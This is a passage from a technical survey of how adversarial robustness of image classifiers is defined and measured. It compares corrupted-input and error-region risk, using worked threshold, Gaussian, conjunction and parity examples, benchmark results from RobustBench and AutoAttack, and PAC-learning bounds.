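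Mądry and colleagues knew that a perturbation ball could be too large. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban had reported 70% accuracy in 2015 against perturbations of up to 0.7 per pixel. Mądry and colleagues replied that an adversary who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, "thus fooling any classifier". With ten equally common classes, robust accuracy could then be no higher than 10%, so the reported 70% must have come from a weak attack. But a grey square shows no digit, so no answer to it is a misclassification in the error-region sense. Mądry and colleagues also printed MNIST images at an ℓ2 distance of 4.5 that they thought might confuse a person, although their network still had quite good accuracy at that distance.

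### From a training objective to a definition of error

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, which shares three authors with the 2017 paper, gave the measure the form that later theory uses. For a distribution $P$ over labelled inputs and a perturbation set $\mathcal B(x)$ around each $x$, they define the robust classification error of $f$ as

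$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\exists x'\in\mathcal B(x):\ f(x')\neq y\big].$$

This is the corrupted-input risk with the observed label $y$ in place of $c(x)$. The two differ when the same input can occur with different labels, as in the model that Schmidt and colleagues went on to study.

In that model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The input is a list of $d$ numbers equal to $y\theta^*$ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate. The unknown vector $\theta^*$ has length $\sqrt d$, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size, while $\sigma$ may be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$. The label is hard to predict from any single coordinate when $d$ is large, but all the coordinates together determine it almost perfectly.

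One labelled example $(x,y)$ is enough to learn an accurate classifier. The classifier uses $w=yx$ and labels each new input $x'$ by the sign of $\langle w,x'\rangle$, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. With high probability, it mislabels at most 1% of new inputs.

An adversary who may move each coordinate by $\varepsilon$ pushes every one of them against the sign of the matching weight. This lowers the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. The classifier survives on $(x,y)$ only if

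$$y\langle w,x\rangle>\varepsilon\|w\|_1.$$

A rough calculation shows why this takes more data. If $w$ is the average of $yx$ over $n$ examples, it equals $\theta^*$ plus noise of size $\sigma/\sqrt n$ per coordinate. The left side is about $d$ for any $n$. When $n$ is small, the weights are mostly noise, so the right side is about $\varepsilon d\sigma/\sqrt n$. The left side is larger once $n$ exceeds roughly $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, which is proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ when $\sigma$ is proportional to $d^{1/4}$.

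Schmidt and colleagues prove that this number of examples is sufficient, up to a constant, for $\varepsilon$ between $\tfrac14d^{-1/4}$ and $\tfrac14$. They also prove that with fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of nearly 1/2, about the same as a classifier that always gives the same answer. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, robust learning therefore needs about $\sqrt d$ times as many examples as ordinary learning, ignoring the logarithmic factor. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 colour values, $\sqrt d$ is about 55.

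The lower bound follows from what the learner still doesn't know after $n$ examples. Given those examples, a new positive input comes from a Gaussian centred at some point $\bar z$, and a new negative one from the same Gaussian centred at $-\bar z$. When $n$ is small, every coordinate of $\bar z$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$, so the adversary can subtract $\bar z$ from positive inputs and add it to negative ones. Both then have the same distribution, and the learner can only guess.

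In high dimensions, nearly all the errors that the theorem counts are real errors rather than false alarms, because the perturbation almost never changes the best possible label. Given $\theta^*$, that label is the sign of $\langle\theta^*,x\rangle$. This inner product typically has magnitude about $d$, give or take an amount of order $d^{3/4}$, and a perturbation with $\varepsilon\leq1/4$ can shift it by at most $d/4$.

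In the second model, each coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$ and agrees with the class only slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many examples. But a perturbation smaller than 1 cannot change a coordinate's sign, so a classifier can round every coordinate back to $\pm1$, recover the original input and learn from a single example. On MNIST, where images are nearly black and white, a fixed rounding layer reduced the number of training images that networks needed. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

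### Two lines of work with one comparison

Feige and colleagues' 2015 game also scores the answer to a corrupted input against the original input's label, but the two set-ups have little else in common.

| | Feige and colleagues | Mądry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | finite sets of originals and corrupted inputs, which may differ | one space of real vectors for both |
| Allowed changes | at most $m$ listed corruptions, with no distance | every point in a ball |
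| Learner's answer | a random mixture of classifiers | one deterministic network |
| Training inputs | all corruptions, with changing weights | one approximate worst case per input |
| Support for the method | proof of near-optimal loss | experiments |

The 2015 algorithm stores a weight for every possible corruption, which is impossible for images. If each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values can change by up to 8 in either direction, it has up to 17 possible values, so the ball contains as many as $17^{3072}$ images, a number with about 3,800 digits. PGD avoids listing the corruptions by following a gradient to one of them.

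Putting original and corrupted inputs in one space also lets a critic ask whether the corruption changed the correct label. A perturbed photograph usually still has a correct label, unlike some corrupted employee records, but that label may differ from the original's.

Nothing in the papers indicates that the first line of work led to the second. Mądry and colleagues trace their formulation to robust optimization, the study of decisions that must hold up in the worst case within a stated range, and through it to the statistician Abraham Wald. They cite Wald's papers of 1939 and 1945, the later one about decision rules that minimize the maximum risk, and the 2009 textbook *Robust Optimization* by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski. They also credit two 2015 papers, one of them by Shaham and colleagues, with earlier versions of the min-max problem for adversarial training. Neither they nor Schmidt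 and colleagues cite Feige, Mansour and Schapire. Schmidt and colleagues write that they know of no work on robustness at test time in the PAC framework, the standard theory of how many examples a class of classifiers requires, although Feige and colleagues had published a bound of that kind three years before.

Feige and colleagues cite the same 2009 textbook but call its field "remotely related". They explain that researchers in that field usually measure a change by its size, while their own work does not assume any measure of distance between inputs. They also wanted to derive algorithms that resist corruption, rather than examine how stable a given algorithm is, as the field mostly does.

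In 2018, Diochnos and colleagues grouped both lines of work as "corrupted instance" definitions, based on what the definitions compare. They described the work of Mądry, Schmidt and their colleagues as a more recent framework, inspired by robust optimization, in which the adversary has exponentially more ways to corrupt an input.

### Why researchers adopted it

Nothing in the min-max form requires a fixed label. The error-region version would be

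$$\min_\theta\ \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{x\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,c(x+\delta))\Big],$$

which is just as much a worst-case problem. The trouble is computing it. PGD needs to know how the loss changes as the input moves, and nobody has a formula for $c$ on photographs. One of the attacks in current use tries up to 5,000 altered versions of a single image, and under the error-region definition somebody would have to label each of them.

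With $y$ fixed, a researcher needs only the classifier and an ordinary labelled data set. The definition also works with noisy labels, because it uses the label drawn with $x$ and doesn't require a function that assigns one correct label to every input. In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, the two classes overlap, so researchers would have to choose such a function, for example the best possible classifier.

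Mądry and colleagues favoured the definition mainly because it covers a whole set of perturbations. If the adversarial loss is small, no allowed attack can succeed often, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Testing a defence only against an existing attack offers no such assurance. A small loss guarantees that outputs usually match the original labels, whether or not those labels still fit the perturbed inputs.

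### How benchmarks score an attack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes PGD as the most popular test of robustness, but one that often made defences look better than they were. One cause was a badly chosen step size, which could stall the search. Another was the cross-entropy loss. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant leaves its decisions unchanged, but can shrink the gradients to zero, so PGD has no direction to search in.

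Croce and Hein's replacement, AutoAttack, runs four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that does not change when the classifier's scores are rescaled. The third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries per image. They tested AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than 10 percentage points.

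All four attacks start from an image that the classifier labels correctly and succeed when they find an allowed image that it labels differently. Some target each of the nine other classes in turn. Such an attack may push a 3 towards "5", and it succeeds when the classifier outputs 5, even if the image now shows a 5. A stronger search estimates corrupted-input risk better, but it finds false alarms as readily as real errors.

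*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. It defines a successful perturbation by comparing the model's output with $y$, on the assumption that researchers typically choose the perturbation set so that all points in it have $y$ "as their true label". The benchmark does not check the labels of perturbed images. For CIFAR-10, it adopted the limits already common in the literature, 8/255 per colour value in ℓ∞ distance and 0.5 in ℓ2 distance.

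The leaderboard excludes randomized classifiers, partly because standard attacks work poorly on them and partly because robust accuracy means something different when the same input can get different answers. This rule would exclude the random mixtures that Feige and colleagues proved near-optimal.

Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and certified accuracy gives a lower bound. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) defines certified accuracy at radius $r$ as the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly and for which its output is certified to stay the same throughout the ℓ2 ball of radius $r$. Its method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to an input many times and outputs the label that a base classifier gives most often. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) combines the two conditions into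 one, requiring that the output $h(x')$ equal the correct label $y$ for every $x'$ in the ball. The average certified radius, which the 2024 paper criticizes, assigns a radius of zero to misclassified inputs, so it is a lower bound on the average corrupted-input distance.

A certificate is harder to dispute than a failed attack, but both use the original image's label as the correct answer for every perturbed image. If the ball around a 3 contains an image whose correct label is 5, a certificate that the classifier answers 3 throughout the ball proves that it gets that image wrong.

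In April 2026 the CIFAR-10 leaderboard of RobustBench for the 8/255 limit had 99 entries:

| Entry | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1st: a 2024 network trained with 300 million extra synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 79th: the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 92nd: a 2020 network with a certificate | 44.73% | 32.64% |
| 99th: a network trained in the ordinary way | 94.78% | 0.0% |

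For the network in 92nd place, the certificate proves a robust accuracy of at least 32.24%. The attack gives an upper bound within 0.4 percentage points of that, which is still far below the leaders' scores. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench was 42.66%.

The leading CIFAR-10 network mislabels 6.32% of the unaltered test images. It labels another 19.97% correctly until an attack changes its output. The leaderboard counts every image in this second group as an error, including any whose correct label the attack also changed.

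## Why can a successful attack leave the classifier correct?

A successful attack finds an allowed $x'$ with $h(x')\neq c(x)$. This implies a misclassification, $h(x')\neq c(x')$, only if $c(x')=c(x)$. If the labels differ, $c(x)$ is the wrong label for $x'$, and the attack shows only that the classifier did not output it.

The corrupted-input definition compares the classifier's answer with the original input's label. If there are only two labels and a perturbation changes the correct one, the definition therefore counts a correct answer on the perturbed input as a successful attack and a wrong answer as a failed attack.

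With more labels, the output may match neither $c(x)$ nor $c(x')$:

| Correct label of $x'$ | Output $h(x')$ | Corrupted-input verdict | Is $x'$ misclassified? | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same as $c(x)$ | $c(x)$ | attack fails | no | agreement |
| same as $c(x)$ | any other label | attack succeeds | yes | agreement |
| different | $c(x')$ | attack succeeds | no | false alarm |
| different | $c(x)$ | attack fails | yes | missed error |
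| different | neither | attack succeeds | yes | agreement |

When a 3 has been changed so that it now reads as a 5, eight of the ten possible outputs are errors whether we compare them with the original digit or the new one. The corrupted-input definition gives the wrong result only for outputs 3 and 5, but these are also the most likely outputs because the image resembles both digits.

*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* calls a perturbation "relevant" if it changes the true class and "irrelevant" if it does not. The paper warns that mixing up the definitions of robustness can make compatible results look contradictory.

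The corrupted-input and error-region definitions are easy to confuse. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) gives correct formulas for all three definitions, but describes the corrupted-input one as concerning "whether the perturbed point is classified correctly", which is the error-region definition.

### A threshold on a line

A one-dimensional example shows how much the two risks can differ. Let $x$ be a number chosen uniformly between −1 and 1. The correct label is 1 if $x\geq0$ and 0 otherwise. The adversary can move $x$ by up to 0.1 in either direction, and the classifier $h_t$ outputs 1 when its input is at least $t$.

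At $t=0$ the classifier labels every input correctly. The adversary can still move $x=0.04$, whose label is 1, to $x'=-0.03$, where the classifier outputs 0. That output is correct for $x'$, but the attack succeeds because it differs from the label of $x$. The adversary can move any original within 0.1 of zero across zero in the same way, and 10% of originals are that close. The corrupted-input risk is therefore 0.10, all of it false alarms, while the error-region risk is 0.

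At $t=0.1$ the classifier is wrong about every input from 0 up to 0.1, which is 5% of the data. The adversary can make it output 0 on any original between 0 and 0.2, so the corrupted-input risk is again 0.10. Originals below zero cannot reach 0.1, so every attack on them fails under the corrupted-input definition. But the adversary can move $x=-0.04$ to $x'=0.03$, where the correct label is 1 and the classifier still outputs 0. It can push any original between −0.1 and 0.2 into the error region, so the error-region risk is 0.15. The corrupted-input risk is 0.05 lower because it leaves out the errors the adversary can cause from originals below zero.

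For any $t$ from −0.1 to 0.1, the vulnerable originals with label 1 lie between 0 and $t+0.1$, and those with label 0 lie between $t-0.1$ and 0. The corrupted-input risk is half the total length, because the whole range has length 2:

$$\mathrm{Risk}^{\mathrm{CI}}_{0.1}(h_t,c)=\tfrac12\big[(0.1+t)+(0.1-t)\big]=0.10.$$

The threshold cancels out.

| Threshold $t$ | Standard risk | Corrupted-input risk | Error-region risk |
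|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.105 |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

No classifier has a corrupted-input risk below 0.10 here. Each original between −0.2 and 0 can be paired with the one 0.2 above it. The adversary can move both to the point halfway between them, where any answer differs from the label of one of the two originals. The paired originals make up 20% of the data, so the adversary can always succeed on at least 10% of the data. The perfect classifier has the lowest possible risk, but so do some classifiers that get up to 5% of unaltered inputs wrong.

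Error-region risk distinguishes the perfect classifier from other classifiers, but a small error can produce a much larger risk. Moving the threshold from 0 to 0.01 creates an error region that contains only 0.5% of the data, yet the adversary can push 10.5% of the original inputs into it.

The risks can also count the same original because of different perturbed inputs. Suppose $t=0.05$ and $x=0.08$. An attack that moves as far as it can towards the other class reaches $x'=-0.02$, where the classifier correctly outputs 0, so this example is a false alarm. But the adversary could have stopped at $x'=0.02$, where the classifier outputs 0 and the correct label is 1, so the original still belongs in the error-region count. Asking people to label only the images that an attack outputs can therefore miss real errors elsewhere in the perturbation set.

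### An example with 10,000 coordinates

In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, a perturbation can be small in every coordinate and still change the correct label. Let the input have $d=10{,}000$ coordinates, let the mean vector $\theta^*$ be all ones, and let the noise in each coordinate have standard deviation $\sigma=10$. Each coordinate then averages $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other. The best possible classifier adds up the coordinates and outputs the sign of the sum.

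For an input with label $+1$, this sum has mean 10,000 and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt d=1{,}000$. An adversary who can change each coordinate by $\varepsilon$ can lower the sum by $10{,}000\,\varepsilon$, so it succeeds if the sum was no larger than that. Write $\Phi(z)$ for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The corrupted-input risk is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{10{,}000\,\varepsilon-10{,}000}{1{,}000}\right)=\Phi(-10(1-\varepsilon)),$$

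and by symmetry it is the same for label $-1$.

This calculation uses the label $y$ drawn with the input. Error-region risk can instead use the optimal classifier as the ground truth, as *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* does for this model. The optimal classifier then has zero error-region risk by construction. Its corrupted-input risk is practically unchanged, because it disagrees with $y$ on fewer than one in $10^{23}$ inputs.

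A classifier that always outputs $+1$ makes a useful comparison:

| $\varepsilon$ | Optimal classifier: corrupted-input risk | Optimal classifier: error-region risk | Constant classifier: corrupted-input risk | Constant classifier: error-region risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $3\times10^{-14}$ | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1.1 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.92 |

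At $\varepsilon=1.1$, corrupted-input risk ranks the constant classifier, which ignores its input, above the optimal one.

A change of 1 per coordinate is only a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, but it has a large effect because the adversary moves all 10,000 coordinates in the same direction. If each coordinate moved up or down by 1 at random, the sum would typically change by only about 100. Testing with random perturbations would therefore make labels seem safe at a perturbation size where an adversary could change half of them.

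Whether the optimal classifier is wrong depends on what it is meant to predict. Suppose an original input with label $+1$ has a sum of 9,200, and the adversary subtracts 1 from every coordinate, leaving a sum of −800. If an unaltered input had this sum, the label $-1$ would be about nine million times as likely as $+1$. But if we know that the adversary always shifts every coordinate by 1 towards the other class, the two labels are equally likely, because both classes have exactly the same distribution after the attack. No classifier can then do better than guessing at the original label.

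In this example, the ground truth near the boundary is arguably only a convention, because the model produces a sum between −1,000 and 1,000 less than once in $10^{18}$ draws, so almost no real data would test the labels there. This objection does not apply to the threshold example, where unaltered inputs occur on both sides of zero and arbitrarily close to it. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* goes further than this objection and does not count a perturbed input as adversarial if it lies outside the input domain, because the classifier is not required to label it.

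Label changes are negligible for $\varepsilon\leq1/4$, the range covered by Schmidt and colleagues' positive result. Their proof also assumes that $\sigma$ is at most $d^{1/4}/32$, or about 0.31 here, which is less noise than this example has. At that noise level, a typical sum would still be 240 standard deviations from zero after the attack. They note that larger perturbations can make it impossible for any classifier to be robust.

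### Attacks that leave the true score alone

In the Gaussian example, an attack on the optimal classifier can succeed only by changing the sum that determines the correct label. An attack on a less accurate classifier can also succeed without changing that sum. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, work out when such attacks exist for linear classifiers. In their setting, an input $x$ has true score $\langle w_\star,x\rangle$, where $w_\star$ are the ground-truth weights, and the classifier has weights $\hat w$. They call an attack "consistent" if it changes the classifier's output but not the true score.

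A consistent perturbation must be perpendicular to $w_\star$, so only the part of $\hat w$ perpendicular to $w_\star$ helps the adversary. Call this part $\hat w_\perp$. For ℓ2 perturbations of size up to $\varepsilon$, a consistent attack exists if and only if

$$\varepsilon\,\|\hat w_\perp\|_2\geq|\langle\hat w,x\rangle|.$$

Without the restriction, the adversary needs only $\varepsilon\|\hat w\|_2\geq|\langle\hat w,x\rangle|$. The ratio of the two norms is the sine of the angle between $\hat w$ and $w_\star$. If the angle is 30 degrees, the ratio is 0.5, so an adversary who must keep the true score unchanged needs a perturbation twice as large. If $\hat w$ and $w_\star$ point in the same direction, the ratio is zero and no consistent attack of any size exists.

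Vilucchio and colleagues show that when labels are noise-free and inputs are Gaussian and centred on zero, the risk from consistent attacks of size $\varepsilon$ equals the corrupted-input risk at size $\rho\varepsilon$, where $\rho$ is the ratio.

Keeping the true score fixed is stricter than keeping the label fixed, because a score can change without crossing zero. The risk from consistent attacks is therefore at most the risk from label-preserving attacks, which is at most the corrupted-input risk. But corrupted-input risk can be lower than error-region risk, which also includes missed errors. In the threshold example with $t=0.1$, corrupted-input risk was 0.10 and error-region risk was 0.15.

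### How large the gap can be

The difference between the two risks of any classifier has a simple limit, which does not depend on the classifier:

$$\big|\mathrm{Risk}^{\mathrm{CI}}_r(h,c)-\mathrm{Risk}^{\mathrm{ER}}_r(h,c)\big|\ \leq\ \Pr_{x\leftarrow D}\,[\,\exists x'\in\mathrm{Ball}_r(x):\ c(x')\neq c(x)\,].$$

The right-hand side is the probability that the adversary can change the correct label. It is also the formula for corrupted-input risk with $c$ in place of $h$, so it equals $\mathrm{Risk}^{\mathrm{CI}}_r(c,c)$, the corrupted-input risk of the ground truth.

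If the correct label is the same throughout the ball around an original $x$, then $h(x')\neq c(x)$ and $h(x')\neq c(x')$ are the same condition for every $x'$ in the ball, so $x$ counts toward both risks or neither. The risks can differ only on originals whose ball contains a label change. Their difference is therefore at most the total probability of those originals, which proves the bound.

The same argument works for any perturbation set and any number of labels. It also covers perturbed inputs with no correct label. Diochnos and colleagues mention images so confusing that people might reasonably answer "I do not know". The bound still holds if we count losing a label as a change of label and leave unlabelled inputs out of the error-region risk.

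The bound cannot be improved in general. A perfect classifier reaches it, since its error-region risk is zero and its corrupted-input risk equals the right-hand side. A classifier can also reach it when the corrupted-input definition misses its errors. In the threshold example, suppose half of the originals are at −0.05 and the other half are at 0.5. A classifier with its threshold at 0.2 outputs the original's label throughout both balls, so its corrupted-input risk is zero. But the adversary can move −0.05 to 0.02, where this classifier is wrong, so its error-region risk is 0.5. The perfect classifier has a corrupted-input risk of 0.5 and an error-region risk of zero. Gourdeau and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a drawing in which the classifier's boundary avoids every ball and the ground truth's boundary cuts through some of them.

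A related inequality runs in the other direction:

$$\mathrm{Risk}^{\mathrm{CI}}_r(c,c)\ \leq\ \mathrm{Risk}^{\mathrm{CI}}_r(h,c)+\mathrm{Risk}^{\mathrm{ER}}_r(h,c).$$

Suppose the correct label changes somewhere in the ball around $x$. If the classifier outputs the original label $c(x)$ throughout the ball, it is wrong wherever the correct label has changed, so $x$ counts toward the error-region risk. If it outputs a different label anywhere in the ball, $x$ counts toward the corrupted-input risk. So if the adversary can change the correct label of 30% of original inputs, the two risks add up to at least 30%, and no classifier can have both below 15%.

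The upper bound also limits how far a ranking by robust accuracy can differ from a ranking by error-region risk. Each classifier's error-region risk may differ from its corrupted-input risk by up to $\mathrm{Risk}^{\mathrm{CI}}_r(c,c)$, and the two differences may have opposite signs. A ranking of two classifiers is therefore certain to hold for error-region risk only if their robust accuracies differ by more than twice that amount. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the top network's robust accuracy is 29.67 percentage points higher than that of the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues. Assuming those figures are exact, the order could reverse only if allowed perturbations could change the correct label of at least 14.8% of the test images. A half-point lead could reverse if perturbations could change the correct label of 0.25% of the images, or 25 out of 10,000.

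### When labels are preserved

The right-hand side of the bound is zero when no allowed perturbation changes a label. Suggala and colleagues state this requirement in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* as a "margin condition", which requires that the best possible classifier almost never change its prediction within distance $\varepsilon$ of an original input. Gourdeau and colleagues observe that the ground truth's own corrupted-input risk is usually nonzero in the Boolean problems they study.

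The condition concerns the distance from each original to the nearest possible input with a different correct label, not the distance between originals of different classes. If originals with different labels are more than $2r$ apart, their balls do not overlap, so some classifier has zero corrupted-input risk and therefore perfect robust accuracy. But the correct label may still change inside a ball. In the two-point example, the originals are 0.55 apart, far more than the required 0.2, yet the adversary can change the correct label of half of them.

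Label preservation is also hard to confirm by experiment. Finding one $x'$ in the ball with a changed label is enough to show that the original input counts toward the right-hand side of the bound. Failing to find one proves little, because the adversary needs only one such $x'$ in the whole ball, and random perturbations can easily miss it, as the Gaussian example shows. Such experiments therefore give a lower bound on how often labels can change, but limiting the gap requires an upper bound.

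Smaller perturbation sets can reduce the gap between corrupted-input risk and error-region risk. In the threshold example, the adversary can change the label with probability equal to the radius, for any radius up to 1, so halving the radius halves the largest possible gap. The amount of data near the boundary matters as much as the radius. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) suggests that corrupted-input risk may suit problems with a strong margin, and that error-region risk may suit those with a considerable share of the data near the decision boundary.

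### The extra assumption behind prediction change

For a prediction change to imply a misclassification, the classifier must also have been right about the original. Prediction-change risk and corrupted-input risk differ by at most the standard risk, so combining that limit with the new bound gives

$$\big|\mathrm{Risk}^{\mathrm{PC}}_r(h)-\mathrm{Risk}^{\mathrm{ER}}_r(h,c)\big|\ \leq\ \mathrm{Risk}(h,c)+\mathrm{Risk}^{\mathrm{CI}}_r(c,c).$$

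This bound must include the standard risk. Suppose two equally common classes are so far apart that no allowed perturbation changes an input's true label, and a classifier assigns every input to the same class. Its prediction-change risk is zero because its output never changes. Its corrupted-input and error-region risks are both 0.5 because it misclassifies half of the original inputs before any perturbation.

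## How far apart can the definitions be in learning theory?

Learning theorists often study simple rules on inputs of $n$ bits, with an adversary who may flip up to $r$ of them. The adversary can sometimes change the correct label of every input. The bound on the gap between corrupted-input and error-region risk is then 1, and one risk can be close to 0 while the other is 1.

### Conjunctions

A monotone conjunction outputs 1 if every bit on a fixed list is 1, and otherwise outputs 0. For example, a lender might approve an application only if every required document is present. Diochnos and colleagues compared the three definitions when the ground truth $c$ and the classifier $h$ are both monotone conjunctions and all $2^n$ inputs are equally likely. Write $|c|$ and $|h|$ for the number of bits on each list. The average distances to a successful attack then satisfy

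$$\mathrm{Rob}^{\mathrm{PC}}(h)=\tfrac12|h|+2^{-|h|},\qquad \tfrac14|h|<\mathrm{Rob}^{\mathrm{CI}}(h,c)<|h|+\tfrac12,$$

$$\tfrac1{16}\min\{|h|,|c|\}\leq\mathrm{Rob}^{\mathrm{ER}}(h,c)\leq 1+\min\{|h|,|c|\}\quad\text{if } h\neq c.$$

The first two distances grow with the length of the classifier's list. To change the classifier's output from 0 to 1, the adversary must turn every 0 on that list into a 1, and a random input has 0s in about half of those places. Causing a true error takes fewer changes if the ground truth has the shorter list, because the adversary can then make the correct label 1 while the classifier still outputs 0.

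Suppose $n=100$, the ground truth requires 20 particular bits to be 1, and the classifier requires all 100 to be 1. The classifier is wrong only if the 20 bits are all 1 and some other bit is 0, which happens for about one random input in a million. A typical input has ten 0s among the 20 bits. Flipping those ten makes the correct label 1, but the classifier still outputs 0 because about 40 of the other 80 bits are 0. The average distance to a true error is therefore about 10 flips.

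Under the corrupted-input definition, an attack on a typical input succeeds only if the classifier outputs 1, because the original label is almost always 0. That requires changing all of the input's roughly fifty 0s to 1s. The distance under this definition is therefore about 50 flips, which overstates the classifier's robustness fivefold. Such an attack doesn't cause an error, because the classifier outputs 1 only on the string of all 1s, where 1 is the correct label.

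The risks differ even more than the distances. With 21 flips, the adversary can move every input into the error region, so the error-region risk is 1, while the corrupted-input risk at the same radius is still about one in a million.

FIND-S, a textbook learning algorithm, produces classifiers like this one. It starts with all $n$ bits on its list. For each training example with label 1, it removes the bits that are 0 in that example, since the ground truth cannot require them. Diochnos and colleagues ran it with $n=100$ and 7,232 training examples, enough to guarantee a standard risk of at most 1% with probability 95%. They did 500 runs for each of 30 ground-truth lengths and estimated the distances in each run from 10,000 new inputs.

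If the ground truth requires 20 bits, a training set of this size has less than a 1% chance of containing an example with label 1. Without one, FIND-S keeps all 100 bits. For ground truths of 20 to 99 bits, the prediction-change and corrupted-input distances were both about 50 flips, while the error-region distance was about $|c|/2$. FIND-S exactly identified ground truths of up to eight bits, which made the error-region distance infinite.

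The gap depends on the learning algorithm. Diochnos and colleagues also tested the swapping algorithm, which adds, removes or exchanges one bit at a time. At the accuracy they chose, its classifiers use at most eight bits. For ground truths of 20 bits or more, the distances under the three definitions were nearly equal. When a classifier uses so few bits, an attacker can easily switch its output to 1 while the correct label stays 0, so the same attack succeeds under all three definitions.

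The theorems and the reasoning behind them give these approximate figures for a ground truth of 20 bits:

| Classifier | Standard risk | Corrupted-input distance | Error-region distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ground truth itself | 0 | 10 flips | infinite |
| All 100 bits | 0.000001 | 50 flips | 10 flips |
| Eight of the 20 bits | 0.004 | 4 flips | 4 flips |

The corrupted-input distance is five times as large for the classifier with 80 needless bits as for the ground truth.

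### Parity

For parity functions, corrupted-input risk overstates the error. A parity function outputs 1 if the number of 1s among a chosen set of bits is odd, and 0 if it is even. Flipping any one of the chosen bits changes the correct label of any input. The ground truth therefore has a corrupted-input risk of 1 under any data distribution when the adversary can flip one bit, although its error-region risk is 0.

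If all inputs are equally likely, a classifier that always outputs 0 has a corrupted-input risk of 1/2. No classifier can do better, because each input has a partner that differs from it in one chosen bit and has the opposite label, and the adversary can make the two indistinguishable.

Gourdeau proves that when inputs are uniform and the adversary can flip one bit, the constant classifier 0 always has a lower corrupted-input risk than a ground truth that is a monotone conjunction. A monotone conjunction of $k$ bits outputs 1 only when all $k$ bits are 1. The constant classifier fails only on inputs whose correct label is 1, which have probability $1/2^k$. The ground truth fails on those inputs and also on inputs where exactly one of the $k$ bits is 0, so its risk is $(k+1)/2^k$. With three bits, the risks are 1/8 for the constant classifier and 1/2 for the ground truth.

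### Learning under corrupted-input risk

Theorists also ask whether a learner can reach low risk from a reasonable number of examples. In the standard PAC framework, the learner must succeed for every distribution of the data, and a class $\mathcal H$ of classifiers is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The learner can then succeed by choosing the classifier in $\mathcal H$ with the fewest training errors.

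Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, studied learning under corrupted-input risk with arbitrary perturbation sets, including infinite ones. They proved that a finite VC dimension is still enough for learning, but that the learner may have to be improper, meaning it outputs a classifier outside $\mathcal H$. For some classes of VC dimension 1, no proper learner succeeds, however many examples it is given.

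A simplified version of their construction shows why. Take $3m$ originals, all with label 1, whose perturbation sets do not overlap. Every classifier in the class outputs 1 everywhere except at $m$ weak points, where it outputs 0. Each of a classifier's weak points lies in the perturbation set of a different original, and no two classifiers share a weak point. The VC dimension is at most 1, because no pair of inputs can receive all four combinations of labels.

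Now suppose the data come from only $2m$ of the originals, picked at random. One classifier has all its weak points around the other $m$, so it is perfectly robust on the data. After seeing $m$ examples, a proper learner can avoid every classifier with a weak point around an original it has seen. But the classifier it chooses must still have $m$ weak points around unseen originals, and at least half of the unseen originals belong to the data. On average, the adversary can therefore defeat the chosen classifier on at least a quarter of the data.

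An improper learner can take a majority vote among three classifiers. At any point, at most one of the three outputs 0, so the vote is always 1 and the adversary never succeeds. Montasser and colleagues combine constructions of this kind for all values of $m$ into a single class on which proper learners fail at every sample size.

Their general method needed a number of examples that could grow exponentially with the VC dimension $d$. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved that a number proportional to $d$ is enough. The method is a form of bagging, a standard technique that trains many classifiers on random resamples of the data:

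1. Pick a random number $t$ between $n/4$ and $n-1$, where $n$ is now the number of training examples.
2. Draw $t$ examples, with replacement, from the first $t$ in the training set.
3. Find the classifier in $\mathcal H$ that the adversary can defeat on the fewest of these examples.
4. Repeat these steps, then output the majority vote of all the classifiers found.

If some classifier in $\mathcal H$ has zero corrupted-input risk, the vote's risk is at most a constant times $(d+\log(1/\delta))/n$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. A single classifier from step 3 may fail on some perturbation of almost every original input. But Montasser shows that, on average over the data, only a small share of the classifiers fail even at the worst perturbed input, so the majority is usually right.

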